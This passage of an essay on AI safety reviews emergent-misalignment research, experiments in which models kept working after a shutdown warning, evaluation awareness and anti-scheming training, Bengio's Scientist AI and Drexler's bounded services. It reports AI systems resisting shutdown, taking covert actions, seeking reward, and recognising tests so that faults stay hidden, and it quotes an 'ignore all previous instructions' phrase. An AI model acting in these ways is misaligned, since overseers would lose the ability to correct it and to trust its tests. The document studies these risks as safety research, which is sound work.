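A more obvious source of goals for language models is the people whose writing they learn to imitate. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a prompt tends to evoke a particular human persona, which may have aims that aren't in the prompt. The model might predict that a person in its position would want more freedom or try to avoid being switched off, and generate words to match.

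Developers then usually train the model to please human raters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares training by reward to teaching a bear cub tricks for fish. Once fully grown, the bear can just take the fish. Similarly, a very capable model that had learned to pursue reward might get more of it by taking control of the system that provides it, and would then have a reason to keep people from interfering.

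The bear analogy assumes that the model comes to pursue reward as the bear pursues fish. Rewards might instead only strengthen habits that raters liked, such as agreeing with the user. Those habits could be harmful, but a model that agrees with its user out of habit has no reason to seize anything.

A model can also imitate an agent without adopting its goals, as it does when it continues the shipwrecked sailor's diary. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between predicting what an agent will do and being an agent. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) provides some evidence on whether models keep the two apart. The researchers put eight examples of harmful advice about either finance or sports into a model's prompt and then asked it 64 evaluation questions, repeating this with ten different sets of examples. When the examples appeared as demonstrations of an assistant's replies, 32.4% of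 the scored answers were misaligned with finance advice and 33.8% with sports advice. When the same content appeared as documents, the figures were 0.7% and 1.0%.

Reading harmful text therefore had little effect on how the model answered, but a few examples of an assistant behaving badly were enough to make it continue in that role. This is fairly reassuring about the dose adviser, which receives a patient's record as a document, but less so about a general chatbot, which continues conversations in which it plays a character.

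### Narrow training that changed unrelated answers

Examples in a prompt affect only one conversation, but further training changes the model itself. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

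The results of this question-and-answer experiment depended on how researchers scored the answers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes the original evaluation framework. It includes a set of 48 questions on creative writing, vulnerable users, medical advice and problems with humans, and the researchers sampled 100 answers to each. Another language model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. A common rule, which *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows, counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

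In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it didn't depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked each copy 44 questions unrelated to its training. Copies trained on incorrect answers in any of the fields became misaligned, while those trained on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

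Rewarding a model for bad answers can make it misaligned, just as training it on examples of them can. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to do this to o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, and it sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona before it answered. They also looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that became stronger after training on bad advice. Amplifying one of these, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better.

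The persona probably comes from the text that the model first learned to predict. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding it in a model before any narrow training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues amplified single persona features in well-behaved models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The narrow training seems to make the model play a character it could already portray, which supports the idea that models absorb human drives from text. It also suggests that those drives stay mostly inactive until something evokes the character.

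Later work shows that the effect is real but less uniform than the first reports implied. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varies a lot from question to question, and that they could partly predict the variation from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. The effect also depends on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that when training adjusted only a very small set of added weights in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family, 15.8% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. The share fell to 3.1% as that set grew, and was at most 1.8% in a test that retrained all the weights.

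The effect may also be hard to remove for good. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery but attributes most of it to a difference in reply length. Once the researchers corrected for length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a low rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours.

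A vendor might make the dose adviser by training a chat model on old hospital records, some with wrong doses. Wang and colleagues found that mixing incorrect answers into the training data could cause broad misalignment, depending on the proportion. But most of their bad advice was synthetic. When they used natural, human-generated data, the model became broadly misaligned only if it was also slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Honest mistakes in old records are probably much less harmful than thousands of deliberately wrong replies generated by a model. But if the adviser did become misaligned, a test made up only of dose questions could easily miss it.

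### Models that carried on after a shutdown warning

Other experiments place a model in an agent's role, where it can run commands and act on a goal. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the best known of these, which Thorstad (2026) describes in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

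Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. Telling the models to comply with shutdown lowered it to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers added that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% when they said the instruction took priority over any other.

Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but gives four reasons for not expecting future systems to resist when this would lead to catastrophe. No model in the experiment risked causing significant harm, and the result comes from one study of one task. Most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from a single model. Finally, researchers at Google DeepMind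 eliminated the resistance in three leading models, either by telling them how to allow the shutdown or by explaining the reason for it.

He also questions the theory that leads people to expect resistance to shutdown. Staying on helps an agent achieve almost any single goal, but an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want. Whether it resists shutdown then depends on how much weight it gives each goal. This is a fair point, and it suggests that the argument from instrumental convergence needs more premises than its supporters usually state. It is less reassuring for someone who relies on tests alone, because nobody can inspect the model to find out how much weight it gives each goal.

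Neither set of experiments shows that a pure predictor acquires goals. Schlatter and colleagues gave their models a task and the means to act, so the results concern agents. Betley's and Wang's models only answered questions, but developers had already trained them to act as chat assistants. The scoring also measured how bad the answers were, not whether the models chose them for their effects. A suggestion to rob a bank would score as bad even if the model would have given it to someone certain to ignore it.

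The experiments do undermine the assumption that training a model on a narrow task changes it only in narrow ways. A vendor who trains a general chat model to recommend doses can't assume that nothing else about the model has changed, or that dose tests would reveal other changes.

### Tests that a system can recognise

If premise 3 were false, premise 1 could fail with it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose the dose adviser deliberately recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of real uses, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 99.9% of tests. It then gives a dangerous dose in 0.001 × 0.01 of the test cases, or one in 100,000. The probability that 10,000 tests turn up nothing is

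(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

By the 3/*n* rule, the testers would conclude from that clean record that the rate of dangerous doses is below 3 in 10,000. The true rate is 100 in 10,000. With a million records a year, the hospitals would get 10,000 dangerous doses, when the testers had expected at most 300.

More testing would help very little. The testers would need about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deliberate error. They would then probably estimate an error rate near one in 100,000, which is a thousand times too low. If the adviser couldn't recognise tests, the testers would almost certainly see a deliberate error within a few hundred cases.

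The outcome depends heavily on how many tests the adviser recognises. The table shows this for 10,000 tests, with the same 1% rate in real use.

| Tests recognised | Deliberate errors the testers should expect | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Practically zero |
| 20% | 80 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

If an adviser recognised a fifth of its tests, its measured error rate would be a fifth lower than its true rate, but the hospital would still reject it. The adviser would have to recognise nearly all of its tests to hide a fault this common. A rarer fault is easier to hide, and an adviser that waited for a single opportunity could pass every test without recognising any of them, if none offered that opportunity.

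The best measurements of awareness come from agentic tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI put models in situations where lying, sabotage or deliberately poor work would help achieve a goal. They then trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert action before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

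The training also made the models mention more often that they were being tested. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. Apollo and OpenAI compared early and late versions of a model from another training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Its rate rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. This suggests that making models more capable can also make them more aware of being tested, even if nobody trains for it.

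These percentages count only cases where a model wrote down its suspicion, so the true rates could be higher. But the models often guessed wrongly about what a test was for, and sometimes misbehaved even after guessing correctly. Apollo Research found no sign that the models were pursuing long-term goals of their own, and most of the covert behaviour was a reaction to their immediate situation.

A system's awareness that it is being tested misleads testers only if it changes the system's behaviour. If the dose adviser recognised every test but gave the same dose anyway, 10,000 clean cases would be as informative as if it had recognised none. A student who knows she is sitting an exam can still show how much algebra she knows, but her behaviour while the examiner is watching is weaker evidence of whether she cheats. Awareness therefore distorts tests of ability less than tests of honesty,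 although a system with a reason to hide an ability could do badly on purpose.

Apollo and OpenAI ran counterfactual tests on o3, comparing its behaviour with and without reasoning about being evaluated. They found that such reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from models recognising the tests, and OpenAI itself warned that increased awareness may confound the results.

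Any attempt to remove the problem by training faces the same difficulty. If testers catch the adviser in a deliberate error and retrain it, they may get an adviser that no longer makes such errors, or one that is better at telling when they will go undetected. Either would pass the next round of tests. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the kind of reinforcement learning developers use for their products makes models seek reward more. It asked whether the recent decline in visible misbehaviour means that models have become better aligned or better at satisfying their graders.

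An adviser without goals can also do better on tests than in real use, for example because the test records are tidier than the ones nurses type in a hurry. That is ordinary distribution shift, and testers can deal with it by using messier records. But if the adviser's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested, messier records help only if they remove every clue the adviser uses, and testers may not know what those clues are.

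Testers can at least check a simple tool without giving it clues that it is being tested. The dose adviser receives one record at a time and remembers nothing, so the hospital can have specialists review a random sample of the doses it recommends in real use. The adviser can't recognise these tests, because the cases are chosen only after it has answered. If it gave a dangerous dose in 1% of real uses, reviewing 300 random cases would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that the specialists could recognise a dangerous dose. An agent that works for weeks, remembers what it has done and can explore its surroundings is much harder to check this way.

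By the time anyone reviewing real cases finds a dangerous dose, some patients may already have received one. As with distribution shift, that is too late for a tool whose first serious error could be a catastrophe. Before using such a tool, people would need some reason to believe that it had no goals.

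## Designing a predictor with no stake in outcomes

If tests can't show that a system has no goals, how it was trained might. The most developed proposal of this kind is the *Scientist AI*, which Bengio's group outlined in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would be designed to explain what it observes rather than to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it to speed up research, and developers could use it to check actions that AI agents propose or to help build smarter systems more safely.

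The group also expected the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. They contrasted this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical safety argument for the central component, which they call the *predictor*. LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

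### One sentence in the pipeline

Suppose a drug manufacturer's leaflet contains the sentence "8 mg is a safe dose for patients with kidney failure." A language model that trains on the leaflet learns that people write such sentences. Before training, Bengio and colleagues would rewrite the sentence as "The manufacturer's 2024 leaflet stated that 8 mg is a safe dose for patients with kidney failure." The new sentence is true even if the dose is dangerous. They call the rewriting *contextualisation* and the result a *communication act*. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements enter the dataset as plain facts. Text that makes no claim can also be included, so "Hello!" becomes a record that a certain person said it.

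The claim about the dose becomes a *latent variable*, a statement whose truth has not been observed, so the predictor has to estimate it. Whenever a record shows someone claiming X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Another trained component, the Explainer, generates other explanations, such as "the manufacturer wanted to sell the drug to dialysis units".

Training pushes the predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a statement is true given some starting probabilities and everything in the dataset. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the leaflet's claim that the dose is safe starts at 50%. The manufacturer would print the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so the leaflet multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability to 60%. The dataset also contains blood tests from 20 patients, and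 their results are 12 times as likely if the dose is unsafe. The odds fall to 1.5/12, or 0.125, and the probability to about 11%.

If ten websites copied the leaflet, the posterior would hardly change, because copying explains why their text matches it. A model that imitates text, by contrast, would have ten more examples of people calling the dose safe. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a vast number of statements, so the predictor is a neural network that approximates it.

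Contextualisation should also keep the predictor from absorbing human drives. A shipwrecked sailor's diary, for example, is recorded as the fact that he wrote about his fear of death, and the predictor has to explain that fact rather than continue the diary. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies the same idea to people who try to trick a chatbot by typing "ignore all previous instructions". The predictor would treat those words as a fact about what someone wrote, not as an instruction.

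### When the scaffold withholds an answer

When a clinician asks about the 8 mg dose, the scaffold, which is ordinary code, checks whether to release the 11%. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of some harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The designers choose the harm and describe it in ordinary language. The scaffold compares the two probabilities by their *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set threshold.

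Suppose the harm is a serious overdose on the ward this month. The predictor estimates the risk at 2% if the clinician sees the answer and 3% if she doesn't, because she might then believe the leaflet. Releasing the answer lowers the risk, so the scaffold releases it. LawZero gives an example in which the scaffold would withhold the answer. A user enters the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the statement a 55% probability of being true and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure will cause harm. If the risk were otherwise 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7, and the scaffold would return "noprediction".

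This check assumes that staying silent is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that situations in which silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. A ward that depended on the adviser at night would be one such situation. Small risks can also accumulate. With a threshold of 0.01, a thousand acceptable answers could together raise the log-odds of harm by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. The safety argument must therefore also assume that the combined risk from all the answers stays within a limit.

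### Training that ignores consequences

The scaffold is allowed to take consequences into account because people can read its code and see which ones it includes. Nobody can read a network's weights this way, so Bengio and colleagues want the predictor's training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that training never favours one candidate predictor over another because of the effects its answers have on the world.

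LawZero illustrates the danger with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor could learn to do the same if training rewarded it for correct predictions about events it could still influence. But if it trains only on a fixed dataset, the events it predicts during training have already happened, so its answers can't change them.

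This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results, such as rewarding an adviser when patients recover. It also excludes choosing between versions of a predictor by their error rates in use, although that looks like ordinary quality control. Suppose two versions are equally accurate on the fixed dataset, and the vendor tries both in hospitals for a month. Version A is wrong 5% of the time and version B 7%, because A's answers lead clinicians to sedate patients more heavily, which makes the patients easier to predict. Keeping A for its lower error rate would reward it for changing the patients.

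Fornasiere and colleagues compare the predictor's disinterest in outcomes to gravity, which pulls an apple down no matter who is asleep under the tree. Consequence-invariant training still lets the predictor learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, which the scaffold's safety check requires. Developers can also add what happened after deployment to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it.

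The formal definition uses symmetry between futures that were equally likely at the outset. If the labels of two such futures are swapped everywhere, consequence-invariant training must treat the original predictor and the relabelled one the same way, so it can't reward one future over the other. In the paper's example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published prediction influences which way it goes. If a predictor that obeys the symmetry pulls the marker towards +5 on one side of zero, it must pull equally hard towards −5 on the other. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from everywhere, but it could still steer it to zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged. How much protection this gives in practice depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's questions can express them, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

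A simple tool may already meet the informal version of this requirement. If a vendor trains the hospital's dose adviser only on old records, scoring its doses against the specialists', the adviser's effects on patients never change its score. An adviser made from a chat assistant doesn't meet the requirement, because the assistant's earlier training rewarded answers for how people reacted to them. The Scientist AI is an attempt to combine the simple adviser's kind of training with much broader knowledge.

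### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, who criticised Karnofsky's tool AI proposal, proposed another way to remove a system's stake in the effects of its answers. His *counterfactual oracle* is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

Suppose a hospital asks such an oracle how many patients will need ventilators next Friday. After the oracle answers, a random draw seals 1% of its answers. Nobody reads a sealed answer until after Friday, when the trainers compare it with the real number. If the draw doesn't seal the answer, the hospital reads it and the oracle scores zero whatever happens. The expected score of an answer *a* is therefore

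0.01 × *S*(*a*, the number if nobody reads *a*) + 0.99 × 0,

where *S* measures accuracy. If 40 patients would need ventilators with no forecast, the best answer is 40. By contrast, suppose the hospital schedules operations to match the forecast. An oracle that received a score for every answer could then be right with almost any number, and training might favour one for its effects.

The method is slow, since 10,000 questions produce only 100 scores. Its forecasts also describe what would happen if nobody read them. If the hospital reads a forecast of 40 cases and prevents half of them, only 20 will occur and the forecast will look too high, even though it was a useful warning.

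The Scientist AI can learn from every record in its dataset without waiting for sealed answers, but it gets no feedback on new events until its developers train another version. The 2025 proposal suggested asking for predictions about a simulated world where the AI doesn't exist or has no effect, which is closer to Armstrong's idea. The July paper mostly relies on the predictor to estimate the effects of its answers and on the scaffold to decide what to do about them.

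Both designs become harder to analyse when several systems interact. If a second oracle answers the same question about ventilators and the hospital reads its answer, sealing the first oracle's answer no longer removes all influence on the result. Neither scoring rule guarantees that a model has no hidden goal. If the counterfactual oracle lied once in 10,000 answers, the lie would have only a 1% chance of affecting its score.

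### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues try to show that consequence-invariant training would rarely produce by accident a predictor with a hidden goal. They call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the scaffold's safety check would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They calculate this increase using the Bayesian posterior.

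Imagine sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, so that each band contains predictors of about equal quality. In each band, some share of the networks with random weights is dangerous, and *R*_shell is the largest such share in any band. Training may increase these shares, and *C*_bad is a limit on the factor by which it does so in any band. The theorem is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

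After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *C*_bad times its original share, which was at most *R*_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so it is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Nobody has measured either quantity, but made-up values show how the bound works. If *R*_shell is one in a trillion and *C*_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If *C*_bad is instead a trillion, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem requires only that *C*_bad be finite, so its usefulness depends entirely on the arguments that both numbers are small.

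The argument about *R*_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, where the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. To cause it, the predictor might have to approve a harmful reply 100 times for each user, or 10,000 times in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

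An appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every question. Suppose there are a billion questions and the harm depends on 10,000 of them. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, on average 0.001% of its squared length lies in those 10,000 dimensions. By the appendix's formula, the probability that at least 1% lies there is less than 1 in N, where N is a number with 12 million digits.

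### Why the two numbers might not be small

These tiny probabilities depend on errors being nearly unrelated, but all of a network's answers come from the same weights. Suppose one predictor in a thousand wrongly predicts that slow emotional pressure is harmless. Such a predictor could approve all 10,000 harmful replies, and *R*_shell would then be at least one in a thousand instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The same problem arose with the two dose advisers.

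The "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o is some evidence that a simple internal cause can produce bad answers on many subjects. GPT-4o had learned to imitate people, which the Scientist AI is meant to avoid, so a predictor might not contain such a persona. But even according to the appendix, dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors are of a kind that varies easily within a band.

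Bengio's description of the guarantee in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, makes it sound stronger than it is. He said it covers anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do "except if you're incredibly unlucky", and asked what evil could come from such a network. An ordinary random network is harmless because it contains no knowledge, but *R*_shell also covers random networks that happen to predict as well as the trained one. Those would contain a great deal of knowledge about people, including how to manipulate them. They are also so rare that nobody could find enough of them by trying random weights to measure what share is dangerous.

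The main reason to expect a small *C*_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards harm. This is an advantage over reinforcement learning on results, but training can still favour dangerous predictors without rewarding harm. For example, it might more easily produce predictors that search through plans than equally accurate ones that don't. If the predictors that search were also more likely to have objectives of their own, *C*_bad would rise. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden objective would still have to produce coordinated errors on safety questions, which the training loss penalises. The size of this penalty depends on how often such questions appear in training. If they made up one question in a million, a predictor that got them all wrong could have almost the same average loss as one that got them all right. Bengio and colleagues require a "non-negligible"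 share but don't give a number.

To test part of this, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and either searching each loss band for dangerous ones or checking whether the information that guides training also predicts which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous networks in a band would refute a claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

### Whether anyone can build the dataset

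The July paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no algorithm for it. Sorting text into facts and reported claims is easy for a leaflet and harder for a medical record. If a nurse typed a patient's weight in pounds in the kilogram field, treating the entry as a direct measurement would put a false fact in the dataset. Recording it as "the nurse entered 154" would be safer, but most scientific measurements are also reported by someone, so applying that standard consistently would leave very little as plain fact. Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors will occur and want the system to respond with more uncertainty or no answer.

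People can't sort trillions of words by hand. The interviewer for 80,000 Hours suggested using existing language models to label the text and pick out well-established facts, with some human oversight, and Bengio said that was "exactly the plan" for an early version. This is practical, but the safety argument depends on nobody having selected the data to steer the finished predictor. That would be less certain if a language model with goals of its own did the sorting.

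The predictor must also learn what "X is true" means. It might instead interpret the phrase as "careful experts would say X". In medicine, training would penalise this reading because measurements can sometimes show that the experts were wrong. In history or politics, where almost every record is something that someone said, the two readings could fit the data about equally well. Bengio and colleagues expect real facts to be the simplest explanation of many separate claims, and they propose testing pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about the truth or about what someone said. They acknowledge having only partly solved the problem of getting a model to report everything it knows.

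### What critics and experiments add

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system proposed in 2025 would still be unsafe, because its answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. The scaffold's safety check could withhold such a plan, but only if the predictor classified it as dangerous.

The post also argues that a system can't discover causes without acting. For example, if patients on high doses die more often, the doses may be killing them, or doctors may be giving the sickest patients more of the drug. A commenter replied that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes, so a model can learn a lot about causes from text. The author answered that such a model would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

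This criticism seems too strong. The dataset can include randomised trials, which show the effects of a dose because it was assigned at random. The predictor can learn from experiments that people have already run, and suggest new ones for them to run. It can't settle a question if nobody has run the right experiment, but neither can human scientists.

As of autumn 2026, nobody seems to have published an experimental test of the bound. LawZero's research page lists no experiments on the predictor, but this is weak evidence because the page also omits the July paper. LawZero will spend its C$300 million in backing on researchers and computing, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) describes the system as still under construction.

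The argument may not cover the first working version. The July paper says that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning one could demonstrate the idea on a small scale. He thought the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to a "scrappy" early system because the system wouldn't meet all the conditions, but that it would "probably" be fine as a check on other AI systems. People would then have to judge the early system by testing it.

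### What the safety case leaves out

The argument covers only the danger that a single predictor goes wrong by itself in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other sources of harm:

| Excluded from the argument | How it might happen in a hospital |
|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | The dataset contains too few pregnant patients, so the predictor misjudges their doses |
| Misuse | Someone uses accurate answers to poison a patient |
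| Adversarial queries | Someone words a question so that the safety check misses the danger |
| Agents built on the predictor | A program repeatedly asks which action will free the most beds, then takes it |
| Several predictors interacting | Two hospitals' predictors influence the same drug supply |

LawZero admits that a predictor with no preferences about outcomes has no moral preferences either. It could accurately predict that an action would break a moral principle without preferring that people avoid it. Protection against a user who wants to poison someone therefore has to come from the scaffold and from access controls.

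The exclusion of agents matters because Bengio intends to build one. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer raised the objection that people could easily turn the predictor into an agent, Bengio said his group planned to do something like this while keeping the safety guarantees. An agent trained separately from the safety check might learn to exploit the check's mistakes, and he called a fully adversarial contest of that kind "hopeless". He proposes training them together as one network, so that the agent learns to avoid cases where the check is uncertain. The July paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

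The bound also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by what happens. Suppose the dataset contains no hint of the antibiotic that triples the drug's effect. A perfect predictor would recommend the usual dose, and the safety check would approve it. The predictor wouldn't count as dangerous, however many patients it harmed, because the posterior didn't predict the harm.

### What testers would still have to do

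Someone checking this safety case would mostly examine how the developers trained the system, including what the training loss rewarded, where the records came from and how they chose the final version. A million correct doses could not establish these things. Even if the training procedure were perfect, the hospital would still have to measure by testing how often the predictor gets a dose wrong, because Bengio and colleagues' claims about accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation.

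If the assumptions behind the bound were sound, a clean test record would be stronger evidence. The hospital would have good reason to believe that the predictor had no goal to hide during tests, so it could concentrate on ordinary testing problems, such as new kinds of patient and mistakes in the answer key.

The hospital would, however, have to be careful how it used the results. It is sensible to test an adviser on real wards and reject it if patients do worse, and one such decision gives training very little information about consequences. But if a vendor automatically tried thousands of versions on patients and kept whichever had the best results, it would be doing something close to reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. This would remove the main reason for believing that the adviser had no goals.

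## Whether systems limited to bounded tasks can match agents

Premise 4 is that tools can do the work people want done. If the most valuable work required an agent, people would build agents as well, and even a predictor with no goals would do little for safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues in detail for a similar claim.

### General ability from many services

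An *AI service* performs a bounded task on request, with limits on its scope, time and resources. One of Drexler's main examples is a translation program, which takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. It would translate better if it knew a lot of psychology, history and geophysics, but training for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge at translating the text. The program might need to understand manipulation to translate a novel about a swindler, but this would give it no reason to manipulate anyone.

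No single service needs every ability if people can get new services when they want them. Drexler points out that developing a service is itself a series of bounded tasks: interpreting the request, asking for clarification, suggesting a design, building and testing it, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. If AI services could do all of this, people could obtain almost any ability without building one system that had them all. Progress could even accelerate, because some services would improve the methods for building others, but no system would have to rewrite itself.

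Drexler concludes that agents are optional products. He argues that companies and armies compete for particular results, such as a spacecraft design or a defence against missiles, and don't need a machine with open-ended aims to get them. A general agent would also have to develop new abilities, and doing that inside one opaque system doesn't make the work easier, and makes it harder to test.

Drexler's claim is broader than premise 4, however. He argues that *bounded* systems can do the work, and some of those systems are agents rather than tools. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent because it selects and carries out actions, but Drexler counts it as a provider of services because its task is bounded.

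Part of Drexler's argument is true by definition. He defines the full range of services as including anything a general agent could do, so anyone who thinks an agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible or coherent. Critics dispute whether it is feasible. Drexler argues that it is because developers already combine specialised components, and because a component can learn things that rarely come up in training on the whole task. For example, driving records seldom show children chasing balls into the road, but children often chase balls on playgrounds, so a separate model of human behaviour could help a car anticipate it.

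### A vaccine as a chain of services

The AI researcher Nate Soares proposed a thought experiment in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler applied his idea to this case, replying that nobody needs to assign cancer research as one task. It already consists of many jobs, and laws and institutional rules require human oversight of the most sensitive ones.

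Here is how a vaccine project might look if people divided it up in this way:

| Service | What it returns | What people decide | How to test it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target finder | A ranking of the virus's proteins | Which protein the vaccine should use | Try it on viruses whose vaccines are newer than its training data |
| Designer | 10,000 variants of that protein | Which limits the designs must respect | Make a random sample and see how many are stable |
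| Screener | A score for each variant | Which variants to make | Compare its scores with laboratory measurements |
| Experiment planner | Procedures for tests in cells and animals | Whether to run them | Have two laboratories follow the same procedures |
| Analyst | Estimates of protection and side effects | Whether to begin a human trial | Give it simulated results with known answers |
| Critic | Objections to the other services' proposals | Which objections need an answer | Insert known flaws and count how many it finds |

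Every service here is a tool, and the project continues only when a person decides it should. Drexler thinks components like these are easier to test than an agent's abilities, because testers don't have to consider whether a goal elsewhere in the system is affecting the results. He also wants independent services to compete and to look for faults in one another's proposals.

Some problems appear only when the services work together. Suppose testers gave the screener 500 good variants and 500 bad ones, and it accepted 90% of the good and 1% of the bad. In the real project, only 10 of the designer's 10,000 variants are good. The screener accepts 9 of those and about 100 bad ones, so more than nine in ten of those it accepts are bad. Its error rates haven't changed, but the designer produces a much smaller share of good variants than the testers used.

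The problem would get worse if a developer rewarded the designer for variants that score well, because the designer could then learn to produce whatever the screener overrates. The critic might fail to detect this if it were trained on the same scientific papers.

Testers can look for such problems by running the whole chain, but not very often, because each run takes months of laboratory work and ends in a human trial. They might have millions of test cases for the screener but only ten for the whole chain. If all ten runs produced a vaccine without a serious failure, the testers could say with 95% confidence only that the chain's failure rate was below about 26%.

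The chain also relies on its services not manipulating the people who make the decisions. Suppose a committee would accept a plan for a nasal spray 90% of the time and a plan for an injection 50% of the time. The spray would protect 60% of people and the injection 80%. If developers score the planning service on expected protection, the spray gets 0.9 × 60% = 54% and the injection gets 0.5 × 80% = 40%. The service will recommend the spray, and it could raise its score further by exaggerating the spray's benefits.

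Drexler suggests scoring advice by its expected results *if people follow it*. The injection then scores 80 to the other plan's 60, and the service gains nothing from making either plan more persuasive. This removes one motive for manipulation, provided developers score the service this way. Drexler warns that if vendors compete on the popularity of their advice, the most appealing advice may win even when it is harmful.

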